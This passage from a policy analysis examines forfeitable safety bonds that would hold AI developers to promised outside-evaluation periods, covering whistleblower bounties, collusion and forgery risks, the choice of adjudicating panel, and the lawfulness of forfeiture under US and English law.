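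Outsiders need smaller bounties because they usually risk only their time. If a month-long check of a developer's published claims costs a researcher $20,000, and one in five such checks proves a breach, the researcher breaks even at $100,000 per breach. OpenAI's top payment for a security flaw in 2025 was also $100,000.

Paying insiders could also make the bond smaller. Suppose somebody who notices a breach has a 63% chance of coming forward without a reward, as assumed earlier, and an 84% chance with one. The reward would then raise the chance of proving the breach from 25% to 33%, and the bond needed to deter it would fall from $870 million to about $640 million. This would save an honest developer nearly $12 million a year in capital costs.

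### Waiting, forging and causing the breach

A reward that grows with the breach can give an informant a reason to wait. If the reward were 10% of the forfeit, each additional day of concealed shortfall would be worth $5.8 million to the claimant. With the $20 million cap, the reward stops growing once a second day is missing. The terms could also reduce the reward for unreasonable delay, as the SEC did with eight awards in fiscal year 2025. In a later award order, the SEC (2026) refused a claimant the usual presumption of a 30% share for the same reason.

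Even with a cap, an informant may earn more by letting a breach happen than by preventing it. Suppose an employee sees on the release calendar that evaluators will get only five days. If the employee warns management and management postpones the release, there is no breach, so the employee earns no bounty.

The terms could address this by letting the employee lodge a dated warning with the bond holder at the same time. If the developer still released the model early, the employee would receive the full reward. If it gave the evaluators their remaining days, the employee would receive a smaller fee, perhaps $500,000, once the company's records confirmed the original plan. The developer would pay that fee separately, since it would not have forfeited any of its bond. The fee would be small compared with the $255 million the developer would lose by releasing early and admitting the shortfall.

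Bounties can also attract false accusations. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people, and rewarded 48 whistleblowers. It also barred five people from the programme, which it can do after three or more frivolous award claims. Poor tips waste investigators' time, but Beri and Baker, again following Givati, argue that they weaken deterrence only if they succeed.

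Even a small number of successful false claims can undermine an AI bond. In the example above, the reward helps honest developers by making the bond smaller. But if it also encouraged enough convincing forgeries to raise the chance of wrongful forfeiture from 2% to just over 4%, honest developers would lose the smaller bond often enough to cancel that benefit.

In a theoretical model, Paolo Buccirossi, Giovanni Immordino and Giancarlo Spagnolo found that larger rewards call for tougher penalties for false reports, and that reward programmes are not viable where courts are too inaccurate. A larger reward also gives people more reason to forge evidence. Someone with a 5% chance of fooling the adjudicator would expect to gain $1 million from a $20 million reward, but about $13 million from a reward of 30% of the full bond.

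A challenger deposit, discussed in the next section, would make forgery less attractive. The adjudicator could also compare a claimant's evidence with the logs that the bond holder received on the day of release, before anyone had filed a claim. Because of the cap, the reward for 15 missing days is the same whether the developer was careless or lied, so a claimant would have no reason to invent an email showing that an executive knew. The terms could require claimants to hand over all their relevant evidence before they are paid, so that they still submit genuine emails.

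An employee might also cause a breach to report it. Someone who controls the evaluators' accounts could switch them off for two weeks, wait for the release and then claim $20 million. The terms should pay nothing to anyone who planned a breach. A developer that can prove the claimant caused the shortfall for the reward should keep its bond, provided it gives the evaluators the missing days of access. An evaluator could not create a shortfall by sitting idle, because the model clause counts every day on which it could have run tests.

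Excluding everyone who took part in a breach from the reward would be a mistake. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit in the wrongdoing. The engineer who switched off the accounts on a manager's orders may be the only person who can prove who gave the order. The SEC reduced four awards in fiscal year 2025 because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, but it still paid them. A bond could similarly pay half the reward to someone who had followed orders.

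### Friendly accusers and hush money

Paying the whole forfeit to the accuser would let a friend of the developer collect it and hand it all back, and even a smaller reward leaves some room for collusion. If the developer learned that an employee was about to expose it, a friend could file first and return the reward. The developer would recover $261 million of its $870 million with an uncapped 30% share, but only $20 million with the cap.

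A friend who files a claim and loses on purpose would be more useful to the developer. The friend could submit weak evidence about the missing days so that the adjudicator dismisses the claim. The developer could then cite the ruling as proof that it had kept its promise, and argue that nobody should be able to reopen the matter. The terms should therefore let anyone with new evidence bring a fresh claim. They should also require claimants to disclose any payments from the developer, and have the adjudicator examine the access records even if the claimant doesn't ask.

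Paying a witness to keep quiet is harder to prevent. An employee with a 63% chance of winning $20 million expects to gain $12.6 million by filing a claim. The developer would lose $870 million if the claim succeeded, so it could offer the employee $50 million and both would be better off. The reward would have to be nearly as large as the bond to compete with what the developer could pay, but a reward that large would let the developer collude with a friend at almost no cost.

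Hush money becomes less practical as more people know about the breach. If the developer had to pay each witness $12.6 million, buying the silence of 16 people would cost more than the $200 million it gained by releasing early, and the developer would also have to trust all of them to keep quiet.

The terms could make that trust harder to keep by treating any payment for silence as a separate breach that forfeits its own share of the bond. A witness who took the money could then report the payment and still claim a reward. Gitau and colleagues want the federal AI bill to forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to discourage protected reports, as an SEC rule already does for reports to the SEC. A similar promise in the bond would stop the developer from suing a witness who agreed to stay quiet but later came forward.

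The developer should not be able to pay a claimant to withdraw a claim. A whistleblower who sues under the False Claims Act needs the consent of the court and the Attorney General to drop the case. A bond's terms could likewise require the adjudicator's consent for a withdrawal, and the adjudicator could continue with the evidence already submitted.

A developer can also encourage silence without paying anyone. It might promise an evaluation organisation earlier access to its next model, or stop working with one that reported a shortfall. If the bond holder chose the evaluator for each release from an agreed list, an organisation that truthfully reported a shortfall would have less reason to fear losing the next job.

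## Who would decide whether a claim was false, and how fast?

A standing panel of three people could settle most claims within six weeks if the developer had agreed in advance to hand over its records. The money would move as soon as the panel ruled, though an arbitral tribunal could later reverse the decision. The UK construction industry has worked similarly since 1998, and its adjudicators most often take 29 to 42 days. Blockchain votes are faster, but losing bettors have accused the largest voters of swaying results.

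### Courts, regulators, arbitrators and panels

An honest developer loses about $119,000 for each day it waits for the refund of an $870 million cash bond, so a six-week dispute would cost it $5 million and a two-year lawsuit $87 million. Delay also hurts the public, because running the missing tests late is useful only while people still use the model, and a newer one may replace it within months.

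The table compares five ways of deciding whether evaluators had their 20 working days. The times for courts, regulators and tribunals are rough estimates, and actual times vary widely from case to case.

| Who decides | Time to a decision | Cost | Knowledge of AI testing | Independence | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Two years or more, plus appeals | High | Low, unless experts testify | Strong | Strong, including records held by outsiders |
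| Regulator | Months to years | Low for the accuser | Depends on its staff | Exposed to politics and lobbying | Strong, if the law lets it investigate |
| Arbitral tribunal | One to two years, or about six months under expedited rules | High | The parties can choose it | Good, if the developer does not pick everyone | Weaker against outsiders |
| Standing expert panel | Four to twelve weeks | Moderate | Strong | Doubtful if members have ties to developers | Whatever the developer has agreed to hand over |
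| Bank paying on demand | About a week | Low | None | The bank takes no view of the dispute | The documents presented |

A court is best at getting evidence from someone who wants to hide it. A private panel can't compel anyone to hand over evidence, but a developer that withheld its logs would lose the case under the breach clause. The evaluators hold the rest of the evidence, so their contracts would also have to require them to cooperate.

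A regulator could run the whole scheme, but it might have other priorities. Costanza and Cornwell considered letting the Environmental Protection Agency administer environmental bonds, but saw a case for a completely independent agency instead. They wanted the body that settled refunds to use the latest independent science on the worst damage a company might do. The 20-day claim needs much less science, so someone who can read an access log and question a witness could decide it.

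### How the building trade gets quick rulings

In the UK, either party to most construction contracts can send a dispute to an adjudicator, who has 28 days to decide it. The adjudicator can take up to 14 more days if the party that brought the claim agrees, or longer if both parties agree. The loser has to comply at once, but can ask a court or arbitrator to decide the dispute afresh.

*2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024) surveyed 166 people who work in the system and ten bodies that nominate adjudicators. Those bodies received 2,264 cases in the year to April 2024. Among respondents, 48% said a case typically took 29 to 42 days and only 16% said 28 days or less. One London surveyor complained that no adjudicator seemed able to meet the 28-day limit, partly because adjudicators feared accusations of unfairness if they refused a party more time.

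The adjudicator's total fee was typically about £13,000, although the most common answer was £20,001 to £30,000. The amounts at stake were most often between £125,000 and £500,000, far below $870 million. A frontier developer would spend much more on lawyers and submit many more documents, so a bond panel would find the deadline harder to meet.

The most common type of case, the "smash-and-grab" claim, nevertheless closely resembles the 20-day promise. A contractor demands the full amount it billed because the customer missed the deadline for disputing the bill. The adjudicator mostly has to check notices and dates. English courts make the customer pay before it can argue about what the work was worth.

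Few losing parties take an adjudicated dispute on to court or arbitration. Just over half of those surveyed had seen none go that far that year, and another 18% put the share below 5%. Between October 2011 and the 2024 report, the specialist court gave 219 reported judgments on whether to enforce an adjudicator's decision, or about 17 a year. It enforced 77% in full and 3% in part, and refused the rest.

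Those figures do not measure how often adjudicators are right. Before enforcing a decision, a court generally checks whether the adjudicator had authority and followed a fair procedure, and it will usually enforce the decision even if the adjudicator made an honest mistake. Objections to the adjudicator's authority succeeded in 15% of the 219 cases, and objections to unfair treatment succeeded in 10%. A bond panel would also need to let the developer see and answer the evidence, even in urgent cases.

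Large international projects often use a dispute board, a panel that can follow the work from start to finish. FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, put such boards into its standard contracts in 1999. Mastrandrea (2024), in *DAABs*, says the aim was to get contractors paid promptly through a rapid, temporarily binding decision. The board has 84 days to give a reasoned decision, and a party ordered to pay must "pay now, argue later", according to Gowling WLG's *A guide to dispute resolution under FIDIC*. If neither side objects within 28 days, the decision becomes final.

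Between 85% and 98% of dispute board decisions and recommendations go no further, according to Dispute Resolution Board Foundation figures cited in Reed Smith's *To DAAB or not to DAAB part one* (2019). The foundation promotes dispute boards, and a losing party may accept a bad decision because arbitration costs too much. There is a small check on the quality of decisions from the Katse Dam in Lesotho, where the board heard 12 disputes. One went on to arbitration, and the arbitrators agreed with the board.

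A standing board can also prevent a breach. Suppose the evaluators' accounts fail on the twelfth day and the developer wants to know whether that day counts. It could ask the board before release, get an answer in two days, and extend the evaluation if necessary. But board members who had approved an arrangement might be reluctant to rule against it later, so a different member should hear any claim about it.

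A demand guarantee is faster because the bank pays on documents alone, as with a letter of credit. The only document required may be the beneficiary's signed statement that the bank's customer defaulted. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's standard rules, the bank has five business days to check the papers. If the demand was unjustified, the customer has to sue the beneficiary afterwards.

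Courts generally stop payment under a guarantee only for clear fraud. In *Edward Owen v Barclays Bank*, an English case from the 1970s, a Libyan customer failed to provide the letter of credit it had promised, so the supplier stopped work. The customer then demanded payment under the supplier's performance guarantee. The supplier seemed to have done nothing wrong, but the court refused to block the payment because fraud had not been established.

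If accusers had that power over an AI developer, anyone entitled to sign the demand could extort the developer by threatening to take $870 million. The bank should pay only when it receives a signed ruling from the panel. That would keep the five-day payment while leaving the decision to people who had looked at the evidence.

### What happened when token holders voted

Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, sends disputed results to a blockchain system called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and anyone can challenge it with a deposit of their own. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives the window for challenges as two hours to two days. The first challenge usually restarts the process, and a second sends the question to a vote of people who own UMA's tokens. Each vote counts in proportion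 to the voter's tokens, and those who vote for the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens.

The system is quick, and most questions never reach a vote. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) traced 159,447 proposed answers on the blockchain and found 1,604 challenges, or about 1%. After a second challenge, the median time to a settled answer was 2.8 to 3.7 days, depending on the software version.

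Hard questions have been settled less reliably. In March 2025, a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April paid out on "yes", although the two countries had not announced a deal. The odds of "yes" had jumped from 9% to 100% in about a day. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reports that many users suspected a large token holder of swaying the vote. Polymarket conceded that the result had come too early but refused refunds. The deposit for proposing an answer was $750, about 0.01% of the money bet.

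A 2026 dispute on Polymarket was about whether evidence that appears after a deadline counts, a question that could easily come up under a bond. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31 and disclosed the sale on June 1. Polymarket's market asked whether it would sell any by May 31. After the deadline, Polymarket added a note that later confirmation did not count, and UMA's token holders then upheld "no", as The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports. Under a bond with the same rule, a developer could avoid forfeiture by hiding the fact that an evaluation was too short until after the release. The terms should say that the date of the conduct decides the claim, and that nobody may add clarifications after a claim is filed.

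UMA voters' conflicts of interest are well documented. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. The ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. None of this proves that anyone rigged a vote, and UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected accusations of manipulation in an earlier dispute over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit.

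*SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, explains why honest voters may not correct this. Because UMA rewards voters for matching the majority, each has a reason to guess how others will vote. They usually settle on the true answer because it is the obvious one to agree on. But if a few large holders visibly back a wrong answer, smaller holders may follow to avoid a penalty. The system can fail when someone would gain more from a wrong ruling than they would spend to get it.

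An AI developer facing an $870 million forfeit could afford to buy many votes. Kleros, another blockchain system, makes buying votes harder by drawing jurors at random from people who have staked its tokens, and the losing side can pay to appeal to a larger jury. But staking more tokens raises a person's chance of being drawn, and a jury of strangers could not safely examine trade secrets. Neither system would suit this bond, although a blockchain could hold the money or record when the developer filed its logs.

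Language models could help a panel judge disputed claims. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions and told them to use only information from before the vote. DeepSeek V3.1 did best, reaching UMA's answer in 232 cases (90%). This measures agreement with the token holders, so matching a wrong ruling would still have counted as a success. A panel could use a model to search thousands of log entries, but a human should check anything that affects the result. The panel should not use a model made by the accused developer or one of its rivals.

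### From accusation to ruling in 28 days

Under a procedure modelled on UK adjudication, the claim about the missing 15 days could go as follows:

1. On day 0, the claimant files a short form that names the broken clause, explains how they know about the breach and discloses any money they have received from the developer or a competitor. They also pay the challenger deposit.
2. On day 1, the panel's clerk orders the developer and the evaluator to preserve their logs, emails and contracts. The clerk also compares the logs with the bond holder's copy.
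3. By day 3, one panel member dismisses the claim if it would fail even if everything in it were true.
4. By day 10, the developer answers the claim and hands over any further records that the panel has asked for.
5. Between days 11 and 21, the panel questions the evaluator's staff and whoever controlled their accounts, and holds a hearing of a day or two.
6. By day 28, the panel publishes a ruling on how many days counted and whether the system card misstated them. It can take another 14 days if it gives its reasons in writing.
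7. Within five business days of the ruling, the bond holder or bank pays the forfeit into a separate account.
8. Either side has 28 days from the ruling to appeal to three arbitrators, who can reconsider the facts and must decide within six months.

The panel can count days of access in six weeks, but it may need longer to establish who knew the system card was false. It could rule on the missing days first, and the developer would then forfeit $435 million at the negligence rate. The other $435 million would stay locked for up to 90 more days while the panel decided whether the falsehood was deliberate.

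The burden of proof should differ between those two questions. The developer should have to prove that the evaluators had their 20 days, because it controls most of the records and promised to keep them. The claimant should have to prove that someone at the developer knew the card was wrong, because it would be unreasonable to make a company prove that none of its staff knew.

The standard of proof also affects the cost of the bond. Suppose that under the usual civil standard, "more likely than not", the panel catches 60% of breaches and wrongly penalises 4% of honest developers, and that a stricter standard reduces those figures to 45% and 1%. The smallest bond that deters a $200 million breach would rise from $357 million to $455 million. An honest developer's expected yearly cost would still fall, from about $32 million to $27 million, because it would lose the bond by mistake less often.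 With less favourable numbers, the stricter standard would cost more than it saved. A sensible compromise is to use the civil standard for the missing days and require clear and convincing evidence for a finding of deliberate lying, since that finding doubles the forfeit and may end somebody's career.

Some of the evidence will be secret. For the 20-day claim, the panel needs only account names, dates and permissions, so the developer can black out what the evaluators were testing. A dispute over a reported score on a biological weapons test is harder, because the questions themselves may be dangerous. Two panel members with suitable security checks could examine them on a computer with no internet connection, at the developer's office or a government laboratory, and take no copies. The panel would publish a ruling on whether the reported score matched the records, without revealing the questions.

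The claimant may need secrecy too. But if the panel's ruling relied on a witness whom the developer could not identify or question, a court might find it unfair and refuse to enforce it. The panel can often avoid this problem by using the witness only to find records. For example, an employee could tell the panel in confidence that someone closed the evaluators' accounts on the fifth day. The panel would then request the account history, show it to the developer and base its ruling on that. If the case depended on the employee's word alone, the employee would have to choose between giving up anonymity and dropping the claim.

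Construction contracts require the loser to pay quickly because a contractor may run out of cash while waiting. An AI bond usually has no injured party facing that risk, so the forfeited money can stay in the separate account until the appeal ends. The developer gets the money back with interest if it wins and loses both if it doesn't, so it gains little by prolonging the appeal.

The person who most needs money during the appeal is an employee who has lost their job. After the panel rules, the terms could entitle them to an advance of $1 million, about a year of lost pay in the earlier example, from their $20 million reward. They would have to return it only if the arbitrators found that they had lied. If they had to return it whenever they lost the appeal, an employee who told the truth could owe money they had already spent.

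A developer that voluntarily signed these terms would normally give up a jury trial over the forfeit. The next section covers whether a law could impose the same procedure on an unwilling developer.

### What a deposit deters, and whom it silences

Suppose claimants lose their deposit whenever they lose the case. A claimant with a chance q of winning a reward R expects to gain qR and to lose (1 − q) times the deposit. Filing stops being worthwhile once the deposit reaches qR / (1 − q). The table applies this formula to three kinds of claimant, leaving out the cost of preparing the claim.

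| Claimant | Chance of winning | Reward | Deposit at which filing stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who sends in copied allegations | 0.1% | $100,000 | $100 |
| Insider with forged evidence | 5% | $20 million | $1.05 million |
| Honest employee | 63% | $20 million | $34 million |

A deposit of $1.1 million would stop the occasional forger but silence nearly every honest insider. It would make the forger worse off on average and still leave the honest employee with an expected gain of about $12.2 million. However, few employees could find $1.1 million in cash, especially if most of their wealth was in shares that the developer could stop them selling. Those who could would face a 37% chance of losing it.

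An outside investor could pay the deposit in return for a share of the reward. But the investor would want to see the evidence first, so the employee would have to disclose confidential records to the investor before the panel had seen them. The developer's promise not to punish disclosures to the panel would not cover this disclosure.

A deposit of about $5,000 would be better for individuals. It would stop people from sending in copied allegations by the hundred, and the panel could waive it for someone who showed they could not pay. Claimants should lose it only if the panel finds that they knew the claim was false or made no serious attempt to check it. If the panel mistakenly made that finding against one honest claimant in 50, filing would cost an honest person $100 on average. The deposit could double after each baseless claim, so someone who had lost five deposits would have to put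 down $160,000 to file a sixth claim.

The scheme would then have to rely on the bond holder's copy of the logs and the cap on rewards to deter forgers. A forger could also go to prison for fraud, which most well-paid engineers would fear more than losing a deposit.

Rivals are a different problem because they may not care about the reward. A competitor that filed a baseless claim just before the refund date could lock up an $870 million bond for six weeks, costing the developer $5 million for a $5,000 deposit. The terms can reduce this in two ways:

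- The holder keeps back only the amount the claim could win. For one missing day at the highest rate, that is $58 million, and a six-week delay would cost the developer about $334,000.
- A company that files a claim, or pays for one, deposits the full cost of the delay it may cause. For a claim on the whole bond, that is $5 million, which goes to the developer if the claim proves baseless.

A rival could still secretly pay an individual to file on its behalf. The panel could dismiss an obviously baseless claim by day 3, after the delay had cost the developer at most about $360,000. A plausible false claim would do more damage, and the disclosure rule would help only if someone later exposed the payment.

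### Who appoints and pays the panel?

Many people who understand frontier AI testing have worked for a developer, own its shares, depend on its research grants or hope to test its next model. Drawing the panel at random would not remove these conflicts of interest. If a third of the experts on a large list had ties to the accused developer, a random panel of three would include at least one of them 70% of the time, and they would form a majority 26% of the time. If half had ties, they would form a majority half the time.

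The appointing body therefore has to remove people with conflicts of interest before it draws any names. It should exclude anyone who has worked for a direct rival of the accused developer, publicly campaigned against the developer, or taken money from it in the past three years. That could leave very few AI specialists, but the panel for the 20-day claim needs only one, alongside a retired judge or arbitrator and a specialist in computer records, who could come from banking or accounting. For a claim about a test score, the panel could add a statistician from another field, such as clinical trials.

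Private bodies already maintain such lists in UK construction. According to Nazzini and Godhe, six of the ten nominating bodies require a professional qualification, and six require a minimum number of years in the industry. Seven bodies with formal complaints procedures handled 2,226 cases in the year to April 2024 and received 12 complaints about adjudicators, of which they had upheld one. The low number of complaints is reassuring, though a party may never learn about a conflict of interest it could have complained about. The UK bodies also have a much larger pool to choose from, with 791 entries on their lists in April 2024, though many adjudicators appear on more than one list.

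Panel members should receive the same fee whatever they decide, and nothing from the forfeited money. Three members who each worked 100 hours on a case at $1,000 an hour would cost $300,000, less than three days of the developer's capital costs on an $870 million cash bond. If several developers posted bonds, each could pay a yearly fee into a common fund, so that no panel depended on the company it was judging. Members could serve a single five-year term and then be banned from working for any frontier developer for two years. The ban would put off some good candidates, and the fund might have to compensate members for it.

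The panel for the first bond would be harder to staff, because only one developer would be paying. That developer could put several years of panel costs in escrow upfront and let an established arbitration institution choose the members. A government or large customer that had asked for the bond could approve the list of eligible panelists, but should not choose the panel for a particular case, because that would give it too much leverage over the developer.

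## Would forfeiture be lawful, and who could require it?

A developer could lawfully post a forfeitable bond today, but an ordinary contract would be a weak way to do it. American courts refuse to enforce payments that punish a broken promise rather than compensate for a loss, and shortening the evaluation of a harmless model causes hardly any loss. Courts would be more likely to enforce a trust, a public reward or a contract under English law. A legislature could require bonds, though an American one would have to keep the forfeit in proportion to the offence, and Congress would also have to offer the developer a jury trial. Neither the main AI bill in Congress nor the September 2026 White House accord requires a bond.

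### Why courts refuse to enforce penalties

Contract law compensates people for broken promises and leaves punishment to the state. Section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, lets the parties agree in advance on the damages for a breach. The sum must be reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Courts treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. Under a separate rule in section 356, the holder of a bond can collect only the actual loss, even if the bond states a larger amount.

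Suppose a hospital chain buys access to the new model, and the developer promises in the contract that outside evaluators will have 20 working days to test it. The chain later learns that they had five, so it pays another laboratory $50,000 a day for the missing 15 days of testing. Its loss is $750,000, and it could collect roughly that much of the $870 million bond. If it skipped the extra testing and the model worked well, it might collect nothing.

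In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), a company selling dried eggs to the government missed a deadline for having them inspected, but the eggs were ready by the time the government asked for them. The US Supreme Court refused to let the government keep the sum the contract set for missing the deadline, because the delay could not have hurt the government.

Judge Richard Posner doubted the rule against penalty clauses, but he struck one down in *Lake River v. Carborundum* (1985) because Illinois law required him to. He pointed out that a company that accepts a penalty clause shows it expects to keep its word, which may help an unproven company win customers. That is also the main argument for a voluntary bond.

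Most members of the public could not sue over a broken safety promise. A promise on a company's website is usually not a contract, since nobody gave the company anything in return for it. Someone who relied on the promise and lost money might have a claim, but few people make plans based on a company's evaluation schedule. A bond therefore needs a named party with the right to enforce it, such as a customer, an evaluation organisation or a fund for independent testing.

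English law is more permissive. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether a clause imposed a burden out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. Talal Makdessi had sold a stake in his advertising group and stood to lose tens of millions of dollars of the price if he competed with it. The court upheld the clause because the buyer had a strong interest in protecting the business it had bought. In a companion case, Barry Beavis was charged £85 for overstaying a two-hour limit in a shopping centre car park by nearly an hour. His overstay cost the operator nothing, but the court made him pay because the charge kept spaces free for other shoppers and funded the parking scheme.

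An evaluation organisation could argue that it has a similar interest in getting its 20 days and in the developer reporting them accurately, but the size of the bond would still be a problem. The court said that nobody has a legitimate interest in simply punishing the other side, and the $870 million figure is based on the developer's gain and the chance of proof, not on what the evaluator could lose. A bond of $345 million, which is enough if the chance of proof is 60%, would be easier to defend. It would also help if both sides had lawyers and negotiated the sum, as Makdessi and his buyer did. A developer based in California could choose English law for its contract, though a Californian court might decline to apply English law if doing so conflicted with a basic policy of the state.

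### A reward or a trust instead of a penalty

Courts have long enforced rewards that companies offer to the public. In 1891, the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler as directed, and said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. Louisa Carlill used the inhaler, caught influenza and sued. The English Court of Appeal made the company pay, partly because it accepted the deposit as evidence that the offer was sincere. In 1971, a Missouri court ordered a museum owner to pay relatives of the outlaw Jesse James the $10,000 he had offered to anyone who could disprove his story that James had faked his own death.

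A reward pays for something, in this case proof, so the rule against penalties does not normally apply. A developer could publicly offer $20 million to whoever proves that evaluators had fewer than 20 days, and promise that person that it will also pay $850 million into a fund for independent testing. The claimant could then sue to enforce both promises. The $20 million promise looks enforceable, but a court might decide that the $850 million was a disguised penalty, since the developer gets nothing in return for it.

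The wording of the offer matters a great deal. In 2021, the pillow manufacturer Mike Lindell offered $5 million to anyone who could prove that data he had presented did not come from the 2020 US election. Arbitrators awarded the money to a software expert, Robert Zeidman, but a federal appeals court threw out the award in 2025 because it thought the arbitrators had gone beyond the contest's written rules. Courts rarely overturn arbitrators for getting the law wrong, which would normally protect a bond from the rule against penalties. But they will overturn an award if the arbitrators rewrote the bargain. An AI developer's offer should therefore refer to specific entries on a form, such as the number of days that counted.

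A trust may be the safest arrangement for the rest of the money. The developer would transfer $870 million to an independent trustee, with instructions to return it if the panel certified that evaluators had their 20 days. Otherwise the trustee would pay the bounty and costs and give the remainder to a charity that funds testing. The 20 days would be a condition of the refund, not a promise to the trustee, so nobody would be collecting damages for breach of contract. If the developer also promised the 20 days in a contract, a court might treat the trust as security for that promise and apply the bond rule.

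If the developer was already insolvent when it put the money in trust, its creditors could ask a bankruptcy court to take the money back. If the developer later changed its mind, the charity, or a state attorney general acting for the public, would have to be willing to defend the trust.

A legislature could remove most of this uncertainty without forcing developers to post bonds. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), the US Supreme Court let Rhode Island keep a $100,000 bond from a railway company that had failed to finish its line on time. The state did not have to prove a loss, because its legislature had required the bond and set the amount. A state could pass a short law making voluntary AI safety bonds enforceable as written, up to some multiple of the developer's gain. A developer that wanted outsiders to believe its promises would have reason to support such a law.

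### What the US Constitution would allow

A compulsory bond avoids the rule against contractual penalties but has to satisfy the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines. The Supreme Court has interpreted these as fines "grossly disproportional" to the offence. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The Court would not let the government take all of it, partly because that was about 71 times the $5,000 maximum fine for his offence under the sentencing guidelines. An $870 million forfeit would be 435 times the $2 million that California can already impose for the developer's two violations, so a court would want to know why the legislature now considered them so much more serious.

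The legislature could best defend the forfeit by comparing it with the developer's gain. A forfeit of $870 million is 4.35 times the $200 million the developer made by releasing early, which exceeds the triple damages of the False Claims Act. If developers had to hand over their access logs, a forfeit of $345 million, about 1.7 times the gain, would be enough. A duty to keep records would therefore make a bond law easier to defend.

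Courts have accepted penalties of this size. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. The court rejected the company's argument that the total was unconstitutionally large. But the implants had injured patients, and a developer would point out that a short evaluation hurt nobody. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the ban on excessive fines protects companies, but some state courts have held that it does.

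Due process requires notice, a fair chance to answer the evidence and a neutral decision-maker before the money is permanently forfeited. In 1927, the Supreme Court overturned a conviction by an Ohio mayor who received part of the fines he imposed. A panel paid out of forfeited bonds would have the same defect. The law would also have to define in advance what counts as a day of access.

The right to a jury is harder to combine with a fast ruling. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own in-house judges, because the Seventh Amendment entitles the accused to a jury. The Court limited that ruling on June 4, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered four mobile phone companies to forfeit between $12 million and $80 million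 each over their handling of customers' location data. The Court upheld the procedure 8–1 because the orders were not binding. A company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins in court, where a jury can consider the whole case afresh.

It mattered to the Court that refusing to pay carries no penalty, the sum collects no interest, and the commission cannot hold an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. A cash bond fits these conditions poorly because the developer has already paid. If an expert panel ruled against the developer and a jury trial took two years, it would forgo about $87 million in returns while it waited. A court might see that as a penalty for insisting on a jury. With a letter of credit, the wait would cost about $17.4 million, so a federal law should accept letters of credit and treat the panel's ruling as provisional.

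Congress could also let the developer choose between the panel and a jury. The Congressional Research Service thinks the phone companies' case gives this approach some support, since a party that picks the quicker forum gives up its jury right voluntarily. Many developers might prefer a private panel to a public trial, but one that expected to lose would probably choose the slower jury trial.

The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, though most have jury rights of their own. The California Supreme Court held in 2020 that companies have no right to a jury when the state seeks civil penalties under its unfair competition and false advertising laws. California could therefore have more freedom than Congress to design a quick procedure.

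Free-speech law limits both what a government can make developers publish and what it can punish them for publishing. Governments can generally require companies to disclose plain facts about their products, but they have more trouble requiring opinions. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A law that made a developer report how many days evaluators had with its model would be much safer from legal challenge than one that made it describe how dangerous the model was.

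False advertising has no constitutional protection, and the California Supreme Court held in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) that a company's public defence of its labour practices could count as advertising. A developer might argue that a system card is closer to a scientific report. Courts protect honest mistakes more strongly in scientific writing, so the largest forfeits should require proof that someone knew the statement was false. The bond should also be a condition of releasing a model, not of speaking about safety, because courts are suspicious of laws that make people pay before they can speak.

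A federal bounty also raises a constitutional problem if private citizens can sue for it. In 2024, a Florida judge ruled that private suits under the False Claims Act were unconstitutional because the people who bring them act as federal officers without being formally appointed. An appeals court reversed that ruling on September 1, 2026. It held that the people who sue are not officers because they do not hold a "continuing" position, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Four other appeals courts had already rejected the same argument.

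Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains that the dispute continues because the court sent two related objections back to the Florida judge. Both concern whether private suits take away the President's power to enforce the law. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that further challenges are pending in two other appeals courts. Congress could avoid the issue by copying the SEC, which pays informants but decides for itself whether to bring a case. The objections concern only federal power, so states can still let private people sue. California already lets employees sue for Labor Code penalties and keep 35% of them.

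The table shows which objections apply to each kind of bond.

| Objection | Voluntary private bond | State law | Act of Congress | Drafting that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against penalties | Applies | Does not apply if the law sets the forfeit | Does not apply if the law sets the forfeit | A trust, a reward or English law |
| Excessive fines | Does not apply | Applies | Applies | A forfeit tied to the gain, and a duty to keep records |
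| Due process | Does not apply | Applies | Applies | Notice, a hearing and a neutral panel |
| Right to a jury | The developer gives it up by agreeing to arbitration | Depends on the state's constitution | Applies | A provisional ruling, or a choice of forum |
| Free speech | Rarely applies | Applies | Applies | Required facts instead of opinions |
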